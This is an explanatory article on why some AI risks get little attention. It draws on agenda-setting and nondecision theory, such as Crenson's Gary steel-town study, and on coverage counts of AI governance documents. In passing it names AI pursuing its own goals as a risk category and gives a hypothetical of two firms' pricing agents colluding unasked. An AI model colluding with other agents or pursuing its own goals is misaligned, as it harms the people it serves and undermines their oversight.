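# Neglected AI Risks: Why Some Stay off the Agenda and How to Detect It

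## What it means for an AI risk to be neglected

A neglected AI risk is a possible harm from artificial intelligence (AI) that receives less attention than it deserves. Attention here means anything countable that people devote to a risk, such as laws, research papers, safety tests, news stories, grants, and staff time. The possible harms range from biased hiring software and leaked personal data to AI-assisted weapons and systems that pursue goals of their own. Some have their own laws and test suites, while others appear as one line in a long list.

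A risk can reasonably receive little attention if it is mild, improbable or already under control. The lack of attention is harder to explain when experts rate a risk as severe, yet it receives no more attention than one they rate as minor. The risk may be new or hard to study. Or there may be no organisation with money that gains from raising it, in which case the gap is political rather than an oversight. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some theory and a lot of quantitative data.

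### The public, formal and research agendas

Political scientists define an agenda as the set of issues that a group of people is seriously considering at a given time. *The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) starts from John Kingdon's definition, which covers the problems to which officials and people close to them are paying "some serious attention", so a passing mention in a speech would not count.

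*The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) distinguishes two kinds of political agenda. The "systemic", or public, agenda consists of the controversies that people regard as legitimate matters for the political community to deal with. An "institutional", or formal, agenda, such as a legislature's calendar or a court's docket, consists of the concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for decision. One government has many formal agendas, and they can differ a lot. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People got no support from Congress or the presidency when it first pressed its demands on them, but it did much better in the courts. Likewise, a regulator may be considering an AI risk that is missing from a parliament's bills.

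Cobb and Elder also argued that formal agendas always lag behind the public agenda, and that the lag grows in periods of war, depression and technological change. Decision makers turn first to unresolved problems and to laws that come up for periodic revision, and these older items take up most of the available time. A new AI risk can therefore be absent from the statute book simply because decision makers haven't reached it yet. Anyone who attributes the absence to suppression has to rule out this explanation.

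Scientific research also has an agenda. Smith and colleagues treat it as an arena of its own, in which researchers and institutions define problems and compete for resources, and they measure it by counting publications and clinical trials. For AI, the research agenda consists of the risks that people write papers about, build tests for and award grants to study.

Each of these agendas has limited room. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk built a model around this limit in 1988. It treats public attention as a scarce resource and gives each arena a finite "carrying capacity". *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya* defines this capacity as the number of social problems that an arena can entertain. For example, a newspaper has a limited number of columns, and a committee has a limited number of hearing days. People who promote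 a problem must therefore compete for a place with people who promote other problems, and they need a steady supply of drama to keep it. *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* summarises this view as holding that the objective size of a condition has no bearing on whether it comes to count as a social problem.

That last claim is probably too strong. *Comparing priority received by global health issues* (Parashar, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) tracked four diseases over two decades and found that priority did follow the burden of disease, but only occasionally. The limit on attention is also less strict than the model suggests. Smith and colleagues tested it using the COVID-19 pandemic, which should have pushed other diseases off the agenda if the limit were fixed. Between 2019 and 2020, their indicators for HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease fell by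 as much as 21% in some cases and rose by as much as 41% in others. New media can also raise the limit. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* found that blogs had a larger carrying capacity than the traditional arenas. A gain in attention for one AI risk therefore doesn't prove a loss for another, and crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces attention to another, needs separate evidence.

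### Three claims in one word

A person who calls a risk neglected may be claiming any of the following:

- People pay little attention to it.
- People pay less attention to it than it deserves.
- Somebody, or some rule or habit, keeps it from getting more.

Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from several AI systems interacting, even if each behaves acceptably alone. For example, two companies' pricing agents might end up colluding without either company having asked them to.

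Counting the documents that cover a risk shows how much attention it gets. By this measure, multi-agent risk gets little attention in both AI risk classifications and AI governance documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 published documents that classify AI risks and found multi-agent risk in 7% of them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it among the three least covered risks in AI governance documents.

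Measuring how much attention a risk gets can't show whether that is *too* little without an independent estimate of how much it deserves. One possible source for such an estimate is the survey of 272 experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts did not place multi-agent risk among the five most severe risks. But the panel gave every risk on its list more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm (roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2030, even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These answers could support either giving multi-agent risk more attention or leaving it near the bottom of the list, depending largely on how one converts a severity rating into a fair share of attention.

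A claim that someone is keeping a risk off the agenda needs evidence about people and procedures, such as a ministry that struck a clause from a draft, a funder that turned proposals away, or a committee rule that excludes the subject. Political scientists call it a nondecision when power, rules or prevailing values stop an issue before it reaches the point of decision. Low coverage is weak evidence of a nondecision, because the lag that Cobb and Elder described would also produce it.

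In practice, one of these claims can be true without another. Parashar and colleagues found that tuberculosis and malaria received the highest priority in most arenas for most of the period, yet advocates still called them neglected. The researchers suspect that eight to ten years of flat funding prompted the complaint. Diarrhoeal diseases had the heaviest burden of the four throughout, while spending on them and the number of clinical trials declined. The expert panel ranked power concentration, the AI-driven gathering of power and wealth in few hands, among the top five risks for severity, so it could likewise receive a fair amount of attention and still get less than its severity warrants.

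"Neglect" is most useful as a name for the middle claim, that attention to a risk falls short of the yardstick, whatever the cause. Including a culprit in the definition would assume that someone is to blame, which should be a separate question.

### Why some groups organise and others do not

The suspicion that some risks stay off the agenda because they lack a backer rests on an argument by the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson asked why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. He argued that they fail because many political gains go to everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to secure them. Suppose a campaign costs *C*, and its success would bring member *i* a benefit of *V<sub>i</sub>*. A self-interested member will pay for the campaign alone only if *V<sub>i</sub>* is greater than *C*.

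Suppose a rule is worth $100 million in total to those it favours, and the campaign for it costs $2 million. If five companies share the gain equally, each stands to make $20 million, and any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If ten million households share it equally, each stands to gain only $10, so none will pay the $2 million alone. A one-dollar donation would not noticeably change the outcome, and a household that gives nothing still gets its $10 if the others succeed. The total gain is the same, but the companies will probably have a lobbyist and the households will not. Olson thought that large groups overcome this problem mainly through compulsion or through side benefits reserved for members, such as a trade union's insurance.

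A funded constituency is an organised group with money and a reason to raise an issue and keep attention on it. People who merely share an interest do not qualify. The reason does not have to be profit, since a foundation or a church may fund a cause from which it gains nothing material.

The expert survey's panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for addressing them. These judgments suggest why Olson's argument matters for AI, since the harm falls on a large, scattered group while a handful of companies bear much of the cost of preventing it. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems have interests that can be harmed, is the extreme case because the possible victims cannot form a lobby.

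The lack of a funded constituency should make neglect more likely, as Olson's argument implies, but a risk can reach an agenda without one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that the same mismatch exists in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where regulators and liability law bridge it. Sociologists of protest object that organisers do mobilise large groups, by building solidarity and a sense of common interest rather than with private rewards. Cobb and Elder stressed that politicians raise issues themselves instead of waiting for pressure.

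### A list to count against

Counting attention by risk requires a risk taxonomy, a fixed list of categories for sorting documents. The list that Slattery and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with partners elsewhere, is useful because it draws on many earlier lists. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for frameworks that classify AI risks. Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using machine-learning software to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant, and 43 documents met their criteria. They later added another 31 that experts recommended, including nine in the fourth version of their risk repository, announced in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

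From the resulting 74 documents the team extracted 1,725 risks. They then took an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the extracted risks into it, and changed it until everything relevant had a place. The result has seven domains and 24 categories. (A companion taxonomy sorts the same risks by cause: human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment.)

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
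| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
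| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

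The average framework covered eight of the 24 categories, and the widest covered 20.

A list made from published frameworks cannot contain a risk that no framework names, so it would miss the most neglected risks. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents in languages other than English and documents about a single sector or a single category of risk. They found AI welfare in only 3% of frameworks (two documents), but because of the last exclusion, a hundred papers devoted wholly to AI welfare would not have raised that figure. Their repository also does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks combine.

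### How the categories shape the answer

The way a list divides its subject can make a risk look neglected or hide its neglect. AI system safety as a domain appears in over 75% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, but two risks within that domain, AI welfare and multi-agent risks, appear in only 3% and 7%.

Splitting a category can also make its risks look more neglected, because it divides the attention but not the severity rating. Suppose experts rate a broad category with 12 papers at four out of five for severity, and someone splits it into three categories with four papers each. Experts may well rate each narrower category at four too. Each then has a third of the attention and the same severity as before, so all three look neglected even though the total number of papers hasn't changed. Merging categories can make a risk look less neglected. The MIT category for power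 concentration combines "power centralization" with "unfair distribution of benefits", so a document about sharing the profits of AI more fairly can count as covering it without discussing who controls the systems.

Which risks appear neglected depends partly on the list used. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers into eight technical types of risk, the largest of which was noise and outliers in data. Their scheme has no category for job losses or power concentration, so a count based on it cannot show whether either is missing. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 types of risk, from 0 for unaddressed to 3 for provisions with enforcement, and found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. Slattery and colleagues, by contrast, found socioeconomic and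 environmental harms in over 75% of their documents. Both findings can be true, since people who list risks can agree that a harm exists while governments do nothing about it. But the two studies also use different lists and scoring, and it is hard to say how much of the contrast this explains.

### The order of work

Anyone who wants to show that an AI risk is neglected should therefore begin by choosing an agenda, because a figure for published frameworks may not hold for parliaments. They should then measure attention on that agenda, using categories chosen beforehand so that nobody can make a risk look neglected by dividing it into smaller and smaller parts. They also need a standard for how much attention the risk should get, and that standard can't be derived from the measurement itself. The attention gap is the difference between the risk's share of attention and the share that the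 standard supports. Once a gap has been established, any proposed cause, whether a missing constituency, novelty or deliberate obstruction, needs its own test.

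## How issues are kept off an agenda, and whether that can be observed

Obstruction is the hardest cause of neglect to test, because when it works completely it leaves no vote, bill or protest to examine. In the 1960s and 1970s, American political scientists argued about whether it could be studied at all. They looked at towns and cities where issues such as air pollution and racial inequality stayed off the agenda. But most of the argument was about what counts as evidence, so it also applies to AI risks that are missing from the agenda.

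### Who decides, and on what

The dispute grew out of an older one about who runs American cities. In the 1950s the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-placed people in Atlanta who the powerful were, and largely from their answers concluded that a small elite controlled the city. The political scientist Robert Dahl wanted evidence from actual decisions, and in *Who Governs?* (1961) he studied three kinds of decision in New Haven, Connecticut: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision he noted who had started a proposal that passed, who had vetoed someone else's, and who had seen their own turned down. He counted the people with the highest share of successes as the most influential. These were mostly different people in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, and that almost any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman among its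 politicians. Scholars who reached similar conclusions became known as pluralists.

A count of wins and losses covers only the questions that came up for decision. E. E. Schattschneider had already argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every form of political organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others. He called this the mobilization of bias. "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized ...", he wrote, a line Steven Lukes quotes in *Power: A Radical View* (1974, enlarged in 2005). For example, a parliament with a committee for agriculture and none for technology will hear about farm problems every month but may seldom hear about technology, even if no member objects to discussing it.

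Schattschneider also noticed that people differ in how much they want disputes to become public. He wrote that when businesses quarrel, the losers appeal to the government and the dominant firms resist. An issue can therefore stay private because the side that is already winning prefers it that way.

Lukes used this idea to criticize Dahl's New Haven study. Dahl had inferred that any dissatisfied group could get into the political system, but he had examined only groups that succeeded and had not looked for attempts that failed.

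### Nondecisions

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made the same complaint in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). They accepted that a person exercises power by prevailing in a decision, but argued that a person also does so by building up values and practices that confine public debate to issues harmless to that person. David Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that the article became the most cited of any the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005.

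In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) set out the idea of a nondecision more fully than they had a year earlier. They counted the instruments of force, along with power relations, rules and dominant values, among the things that can keep a grievance from becoming an issue. If a council debates a smoke rule and votes it down, that is not a nondecision, because the council has made a decision.

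Bachrach and Baratz took their example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town, which the study called Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that the town held to rural values, settled all its business by unanimous vote, and had people without professional training in most of its leading posts. So they kept quiet, although nobody had ruled against them. Bachrach and Baratz thought that the town's leaders might be pressuring them to stay quiet without being aware of it.

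The forms that nondecision-making can take, several of which the encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* describes, run from the crude to the almost invisible:

- Force, as when hired men break up a meeting before it can agree on a demand.
- The threat of a sanction, such as the loss of a job or a contract.
- The use of existing rules, procedures or values. A chair can send a proposal to a committee that never reports, or call it unpatriotic.
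- Anticipated reactions, where the weaker party makes no demand because it expects a confrontation or a penalty. The stronger party need not do anything.

In *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz added that opponents can stop a demand at any stage. They can suppress it before anyone voices it, keep it covert, block it before it reaches decision-makers, or ruin it during implementation. Their main case was Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders deflected the demands of black residents by making certain appointments, setting up poverty task forces and backing some welfare measures.

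The book also changed the definition of a nondecision. In 1963 the term meant something other than a decision not to act. By 1970 it meant a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting" of a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. According to Lukes, the insistence that nondecisions are observable decisions was a response to critics, who had said that nobody can verify a non-event. The new definition gave researchers something to look for, but it also covered much that the old one had excluded.

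Both versions depend on finding a grievance. The researcher identifies people the system seems to disfavour and asks whether they have complaints, including any that never reached politics. If there are none, Bachrach and Baratz said, the researcher must presume that everyone agrees with the way things are. They thought that perhaps only a philosopher could usefully examine whether such agreement is genuine.

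### When nobody complains

Lukes argued that power has a third dimension, beyond winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda. It can shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance, and he thought this was its most effective use. People may see no alternative to their position, think it natural, or even value it. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian women's upbringing led them to accept subjection.

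This idea is risky because it lets an observer dismiss anyone's contentment as manipulation. Lukes accepted that whoever makes the claim has to support the counterfactual that these people would have thought or acted differently without the exercise of power, and has to identify the mechanism that prevented them from doing so.

As evidence for the counterfactual, Lukes suggested watching what people do when control loosens or an exit appears. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables in India converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered a way out of the caste system. These conversions suggest that many of them did not accept the hierarchy, though outsiders often say that even its lowest members did. Lukes admitted that such evidence is never conclusive.

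He also argued that a company can exercise power without knowing its effects, but only if it could have discovered them. On this view, cigarette makers did not exercise this kind of power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. By the same reasoning, an AI developer cannot have suppressed a risk that nobody could yet have noticed.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) tried to apply these ideas to one place, the Clear Fork Valley in the Appalachian coalfields of Kentucky and Tennessee. Gaventa asked why people in a poor valley with rich coal deposits so rarely challenged the interests that controlled it. The study begins with the making of a "company valley", moves on to a wave of union protest between 1929 and 1933 and its defeat, and then turns to the quieter politics of later decades. Because people had organised once and lost, their later quiet probably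 did not mean they were content. Gaventa argued that people who keep losing stop trying, and in time may stop thinking of their situation as something that politics could change.

The valley is a single case, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell defeat, silence and resignation apart. Gaventa's later work suggests that the resignation was less complete than it had seemed. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – revisited* (2019), he objected that commentators who explained the region's support for Donald Trump by its culture had overlooked widespread resistance there, past and present. If people kept resisting, they had grievances all along. That supports the view that power kept issues off the agenda, but it suggests that fear of losing mattered more than any reshaping of what people wanted.

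### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to test the theory is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why many American cities had been so slow to make air pollution a political issue. Lukes recounts that Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities. Crenson then compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana.

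| | East Chicago | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Equally severe | Equally severe |
| Population | Similar | Similar |
| Steel employers | Several companies | US Steel, which had built the town |
| Party organisation | No strong one when the town acted | Strong |
| Year of action against air pollution | 1949 | 1962 |

Gary acted thirteen years later than its neighbour. Crenson thought US Steel had caused the delay, mostly without doing anything that a researcher studying decisions would have recorded. At first nobody raised the issue, because people in Gary knew how much the town owed to the company and expected it to object. When activists began raising it, they made no progress for years. Gary eventually passed an ordinance, largely because the state or federal government was threatening to step in, and even then the company influenced its contents without taking any action on it.

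One of the activists said the company's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible, pat their visitors on the head, and never do anything one way or the other. "If only there had been a fight", he said, something might have come of it. Because the executives sympathized instead of openly refusing, the campaign had no opponent and the newspapers had no story. Dahl's method would have credited US Steel with almost no influence, since the company had neither proposed nor vetoed anything.

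Comparing two towns can't isolate the cause, because Gary differed from East Chicago in at least two ways that might have mattered. It had a single dominant employer and a strong party machine. Lukes points out that when two causes are each sufficient, neither can be said to have made the difference. Crenson therefore interviewed political leaders in 51 cities. He compared how far air pollution had become an issue in each city with industry's reputation for power, industry's silence or openness on the subject, the strength of the local party organisation, and the other issues people there cared about.

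Air pollution tended to do worse as an issue where industry had a reputation for power or stayed silent. Strong parties also held it back. Crenson reasoned that clean air benefits everyone a little, whereas a party machine wants specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a high reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, apparently because the party could use it to gain influence with industry. These findings fit the imbalance Olson described, since the costs of pollution control fall on a few firms and the benefits are spread across a whole city.

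Crenson also found that cities concerned about business development tended to ignore dirty air. He concluded that promoting one issue can push another off the agenda, contrary to the pluralist view that issues gain and lose attention independently. This pattern is some evidence of crowding out, but a third factor, such as a weak local economy, could also produce it by raising interest in development and lowering interest in pollution.

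Crenson measured reputation by asking people, a method pluralists had criticized in Hunter's work on Atlanta. The objection has less force against Crenson, because Hunter used reputation as a stand-in for power, while Crenson treats reputation itself as the cause. Officials who believe that a company will punish them may stay quiet whether or not they are right.

Baldwin raises a more serious problem with Lukes's claim that the people of Gary would surely rather not be poisoned. Lukes repeatedly adds the assumption that cleaner air would not have cost them their jobs, and Baldwin considers this assumption crucial. If steelworkers knew about the smoke and put their wages first, their silence was a choice between two things they wanted. Lukes conceded in the second edition that he had wrongly treated people as having a single set of interests. East Chicago partly answers Baldwin's objection,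 because it was also a steel town and it acted on air pollution in 1949. But it had several employers, so it risked less by annoying one of them. In Gary, it may be impossible to separate fear for jobs from fear of the company, because much of the company's power came from the jobs it provided.

Inherited institutions may also explain differences of this kind. Ann-Marie Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two heavily industrialised, densely populated states that both worried about staying competitive. New Jersey built a robust system of air pollution control after the Second World War, while Ohio, an early pioneer, fell behind. Szymanski examines how each state's inherited institutions shaped its bureaucratic politics. Her cases are states rather than cities, so they don't refute Crenson. But they do mean that a late start is weak evidence of fear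 of industry until someone has checked which agencies already existed and what they could do.

### The case against studying non-events

The pluralist Nelson Polsby set out the basic difficulty in 1963. For every event there are infinitely many things that might have happened instead, and a researcher has to choose which of them to study. Polsby was willing to study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get. If those residents pursued their goal openly, he thought, the method Dahl used in New Haven had a reasonable chance of detecting those outcomes. He rejected an outsider's list of things that ought to have become issues, because the outsider's opinions would then shape the result. The same objection applies to anyone who draws up a list of AI risks that a parliament should have debated.

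Richard Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), accused Bachrach and Baratz of propping up the old elite theory, and judged their argument by the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a theory be open to refutation. If an elite's victories and the absence of any fight are both taken as evidence of its power, then perhaps no finding could count against the theory.

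Merelman also doubted that elites are free enough to do what the theory requires. In his view, leaders have to respect their groups' values, leaders with different jobs come into conflict, and political activists tend to be more ideological than their followers, which gives them a reason to look for issues. He also argued that past and present demonstrations of power are the best guide to what people anticipate. If he was right, even an unspoken threat should have a visible fight somewhere in its history that a researcher can look for.

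Raymond Wolfinger's *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) is the fullest attack on the idea of nondecisions. He argued that the idea rests on unrealistic assumptions about politics, that it requires data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable data support no sensible conclusion about who has power. If people don't behave as a researcher's theory predicts they would when left to themselves, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

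He was particularly scathing about the 1970 definition, under which a decision-maker seemed to commit a nondecision "every time he wins". *Power and Poverty* classed as nondecisions both conservative appointments to Baltimore's boards and liberal majorities on its task forces. It even included the main business association's warm support for racial integration, on the grounds that this deepened the split between moderate and militant black residents. A definition this broad is of little use for distinguishing support for a cause from obstruction of it.

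Wolfinger's article also shows that powerful people can stay silent for fear of opposition. In Seattle, a researcher using the reputational method identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of the top figures favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have banned compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to support it in public, and it failed. Bachrach and Baratz had themselves noted that a president who sends Congress only the bills it will accept does not control Congress by doing so. Silence shows that somebody expected trouble, but establishing who had power over whom takes further evidence.

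Geoffrey Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the concept of nondecisions gives researchers no task that the ordinary study of decisions couldn't handle. He also argued that it confuses covert control, where particular people block an issue, with a general mobilization of bias, which can work against those in charge as easily as for them. He admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that the 51 cities in his study had become "little more than statistical artifacts" and that the study left out the life of each community.

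The distinction between covert control and general bias is worth keeping. Showing that an official struck a topic from a draft takes different evidence from showing that no committee has the topic in its remit, and the two problems probably need different remedies. Debnam's claim that the concept is redundant is less convincing. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied that he had contradicted himself by holding both that ordinary methods could observe acts of this kind and that they were non-events, which nobody can observe. They conceded, though, that their own idea of interests was perhaps too narrow for places where nobody dissents, even privately.

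### A procedure both sides could accept

The most useful reply was Frederick Frey's *Comment* (1971), which divided the work into two steps. The researcher first establishes, from an explicit theory or by comparison with similar places, that somebody should have been expected to try to raise the issue, and then looks for the mechanism that prevented the attempt.

Comparison largely answers Polsby's objection, because it limits the non-events worth studying to things that happened elsewhere under similar conditions. It also helps with Wolfinger's dilemma. If a careful search finds no mechanism, the expectation was probably wrong. Crenson's book fits this pattern well, since the expectation comes from East Chicago and the mechanism is US Steel's reputation. The procedure is weakest for an issue that no place has raised, because without a case for comparison the expectation rests entirely on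 theory.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their articles suggests. In his *Rejoinder* to Frey (1971), Wolfinger agreed that analysts who attend only to open conflict miss many exercises of power, and said he knew of no researcher who disputed it. Dahl had counted proposals that passed without opposition as a sign of influence. Baldwin, looking back, sees the quarrel as mainly about methods and measures, since Dahl's general concept of power had always allowed for control of the agenda. By the end, few people denied that power can keep issues out of politics, but they disagreed about how much evidence it takes to show that this has happened in a given case.

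### Counting agendas over decades

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones measured how much attention many issues received over many years, rather than explaining why one issue was missing in one town. Their *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) tracked congressional hearings and press coverage. Their Policy Agendas Project later sorted hearings, laws, news stories and other records since the Second World War into about twenty major topics and more than two hundred subtopics. It used the same list throughout so that counts from different decades could be compared.

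They found long quiet periods broken by bursts of attention, and they explained the quiet periods in a way close to Schattschneider's idea. A small group of officials and interested organisations can hold what they called a policy monopoly over a subject, protected by the subject's favourable public image. In the 1950s, for example, most Americans who thought about civilian nuclear power saw it as progress, and a single federal commission and a friendly congressional committee handled most of the decisions about it. Critics later associated it with danger and waste, and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees. As attention grew and turned hostile, the monopoly broke up.

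Counts like these can show when an issue reached the agenda, which institution took it up first, and whether the underlying problem had changed by then. If attention to a hazard triples in two years while the hazard stays the same, something other than its severity must have held attention down before or be raising it now. The counts cannot identify that cause, so researchers still need documents and interviews to find it.

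### Signs that a nondecision leaves

Most suppression is imperfect and can leave traces, though perfect suppression would leave none. Most of the signs below are weak on their own. The strongest case combines a matched comparison with a named mechanism, because together they cover both of Frey's steps.

- Somebody voices a grievance and then drops it, although nobody has fixed the problem. A clause that appears in one draft and not in the next is the documentary version. People also drop things because they have changed their minds, so the reason for dropping it is what needs finding.
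- Places that match on the severity of the problem and on their population treat it differently, as Gary and East Chicago did. The sign is only as good as the match.
- A rule, remit or procedure excludes the topic. The date of the rule helps here. A rule that is older than the issue points to general bias, while one that somebody wrote after the issue arose may point to covert control.
- People say that they kept quiet because they expected opposition, like Springdale's school administrators. This is more credible if they said so at the time, and if the supposed opponent had punished someone before.
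- The issue surfaces soon after an obstacle weakens or an outside authority steps in, with no change in the problem itself. In Gary, dirty air became an issue largely once there was a threat of state or federal action.

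## Measuring what laws, company frameworks and safety tests cover

Several signs of a nondecision mean little unless the risk really is missing from the agenda. For example, a clause that disappears from one bill may have moved to another. There are more than a thousand laws, orders and standards on AI, so researchers check by counting how many deal with each risk. The same method works for company safety policies and the questions in a safety test.

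### How to count coverage

The work has six steps:

1. Choose the collection. A set of AI laws leaves out competition law, for example, which may do more about power concentration than any AI law does.
2. Choose the taxonomy before reading the documents. The MIT list of 24 categories is a common choice.
3. Write a scoring rule that says what a document must contain to count as covering a risk. A yes-or-no rule gives a passing mention the same credit as ten pages of binding requirements, so a scale is usually better.
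4. Code the documents, which means giving each one a score for each risk. A thousand documents and 24 risks make 24,000 scores. At two minutes each, a person would need 800 hours, so researchers often hand the job to a language model.
5. Check the coding. People score a sample without seeing the model's answers, settle their own disagreements, and compare the result with the model's.
6. Report the share of documents that cover each risk, and how thoroughly they do so.

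The check needs a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Suppose a person and a model each mark 5% of documents as covering some risk. If both did this at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of the documents, because most of the time both would say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If the person and the model agree on 95% of the documents, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, which is much weaker agreement than the 95% suggests.

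For scores that have a natural order, researchers can use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used one to compare language models' labels with those that two human reviewers had agreed on. With its weights, confusing the top and bottom of a three-point scale counts four times as much as confusing two neighbouring scores.

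### A thousand governance documents

The main project measuring what laws and policies cover is run jointly by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET. Its documents come from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive opened in July 2024 with several hundred documents and was especially thorough on US federal law from 2020 to 2023.

In the October 2025 pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and CSET reports that they used it to score more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update covered more than 1,000. For the update, CSET and its partners also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one they considered more reliable, and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident.

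Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, set out the new scale:

- None: the document does not mention the risk.
- Minimal: the document mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, and describes no specific measures against it.
- Good: the document describes measures against the risk and gives clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

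A document that analyses a risk for several pages but proposes nothing fits neither of the last two descriptions, so coders have to force it into one of them.

In the update, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the most widely covered risks were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. AI welfare was covered least, followed by multi-agent risk, the devaluation of human effort, power concentration and environmental harm. The three least covered risks were the same in the pilot. Small changes between the two rounds probably don't mean much, because the scale, instructions and documents all changed.

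Those rankings don't include percentages, but Hung and colleagues give percentages for a large part of the collection. They used the project's scores for 684 US federal documents that were last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows 16 of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
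| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 |
| Lack of robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
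| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Power concentration | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Nearly half of the documents mention the security of AI systems, but only 22% of those describe measures in any detail. Power concentration gets less coverage on both measures, with 21 mentions and only one document that proposes what to do about it. Perhaps most surprisingly, the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, a central worry in AI safety research, appears in no more federal documents than environmental harm does, although the documents that mention it are more likely to propose a response.

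The percentages depend on what counts as a document. One of the 684 is a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a fellowship in hydrology and raises AI as a possible research priority. It has the same weight as a major executive order. Nobody would expect a hydrology fellowship to deal with collusion between AI agents, so a low share of documents is not alarming in itself. Comparing risks with one another avoids some of this difficulty. The 684 documents contain 2,628 mentions of risks in all, or about four each. Multi-agent risk has 0.3% of the mentions, whereas an even split among 24 risks would give it 4.2%. (Nobody has shown that an even split would be right, of course.)

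A count of mentions also includes laws and bills that are not in force. A failed bill is evidence that somebody paid attention to a risk, but it doesn't protect anyone. Most of the documents in the full collection are binding law of some kind, but CSET's update found that only 44% of these laws were in force, while 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals.

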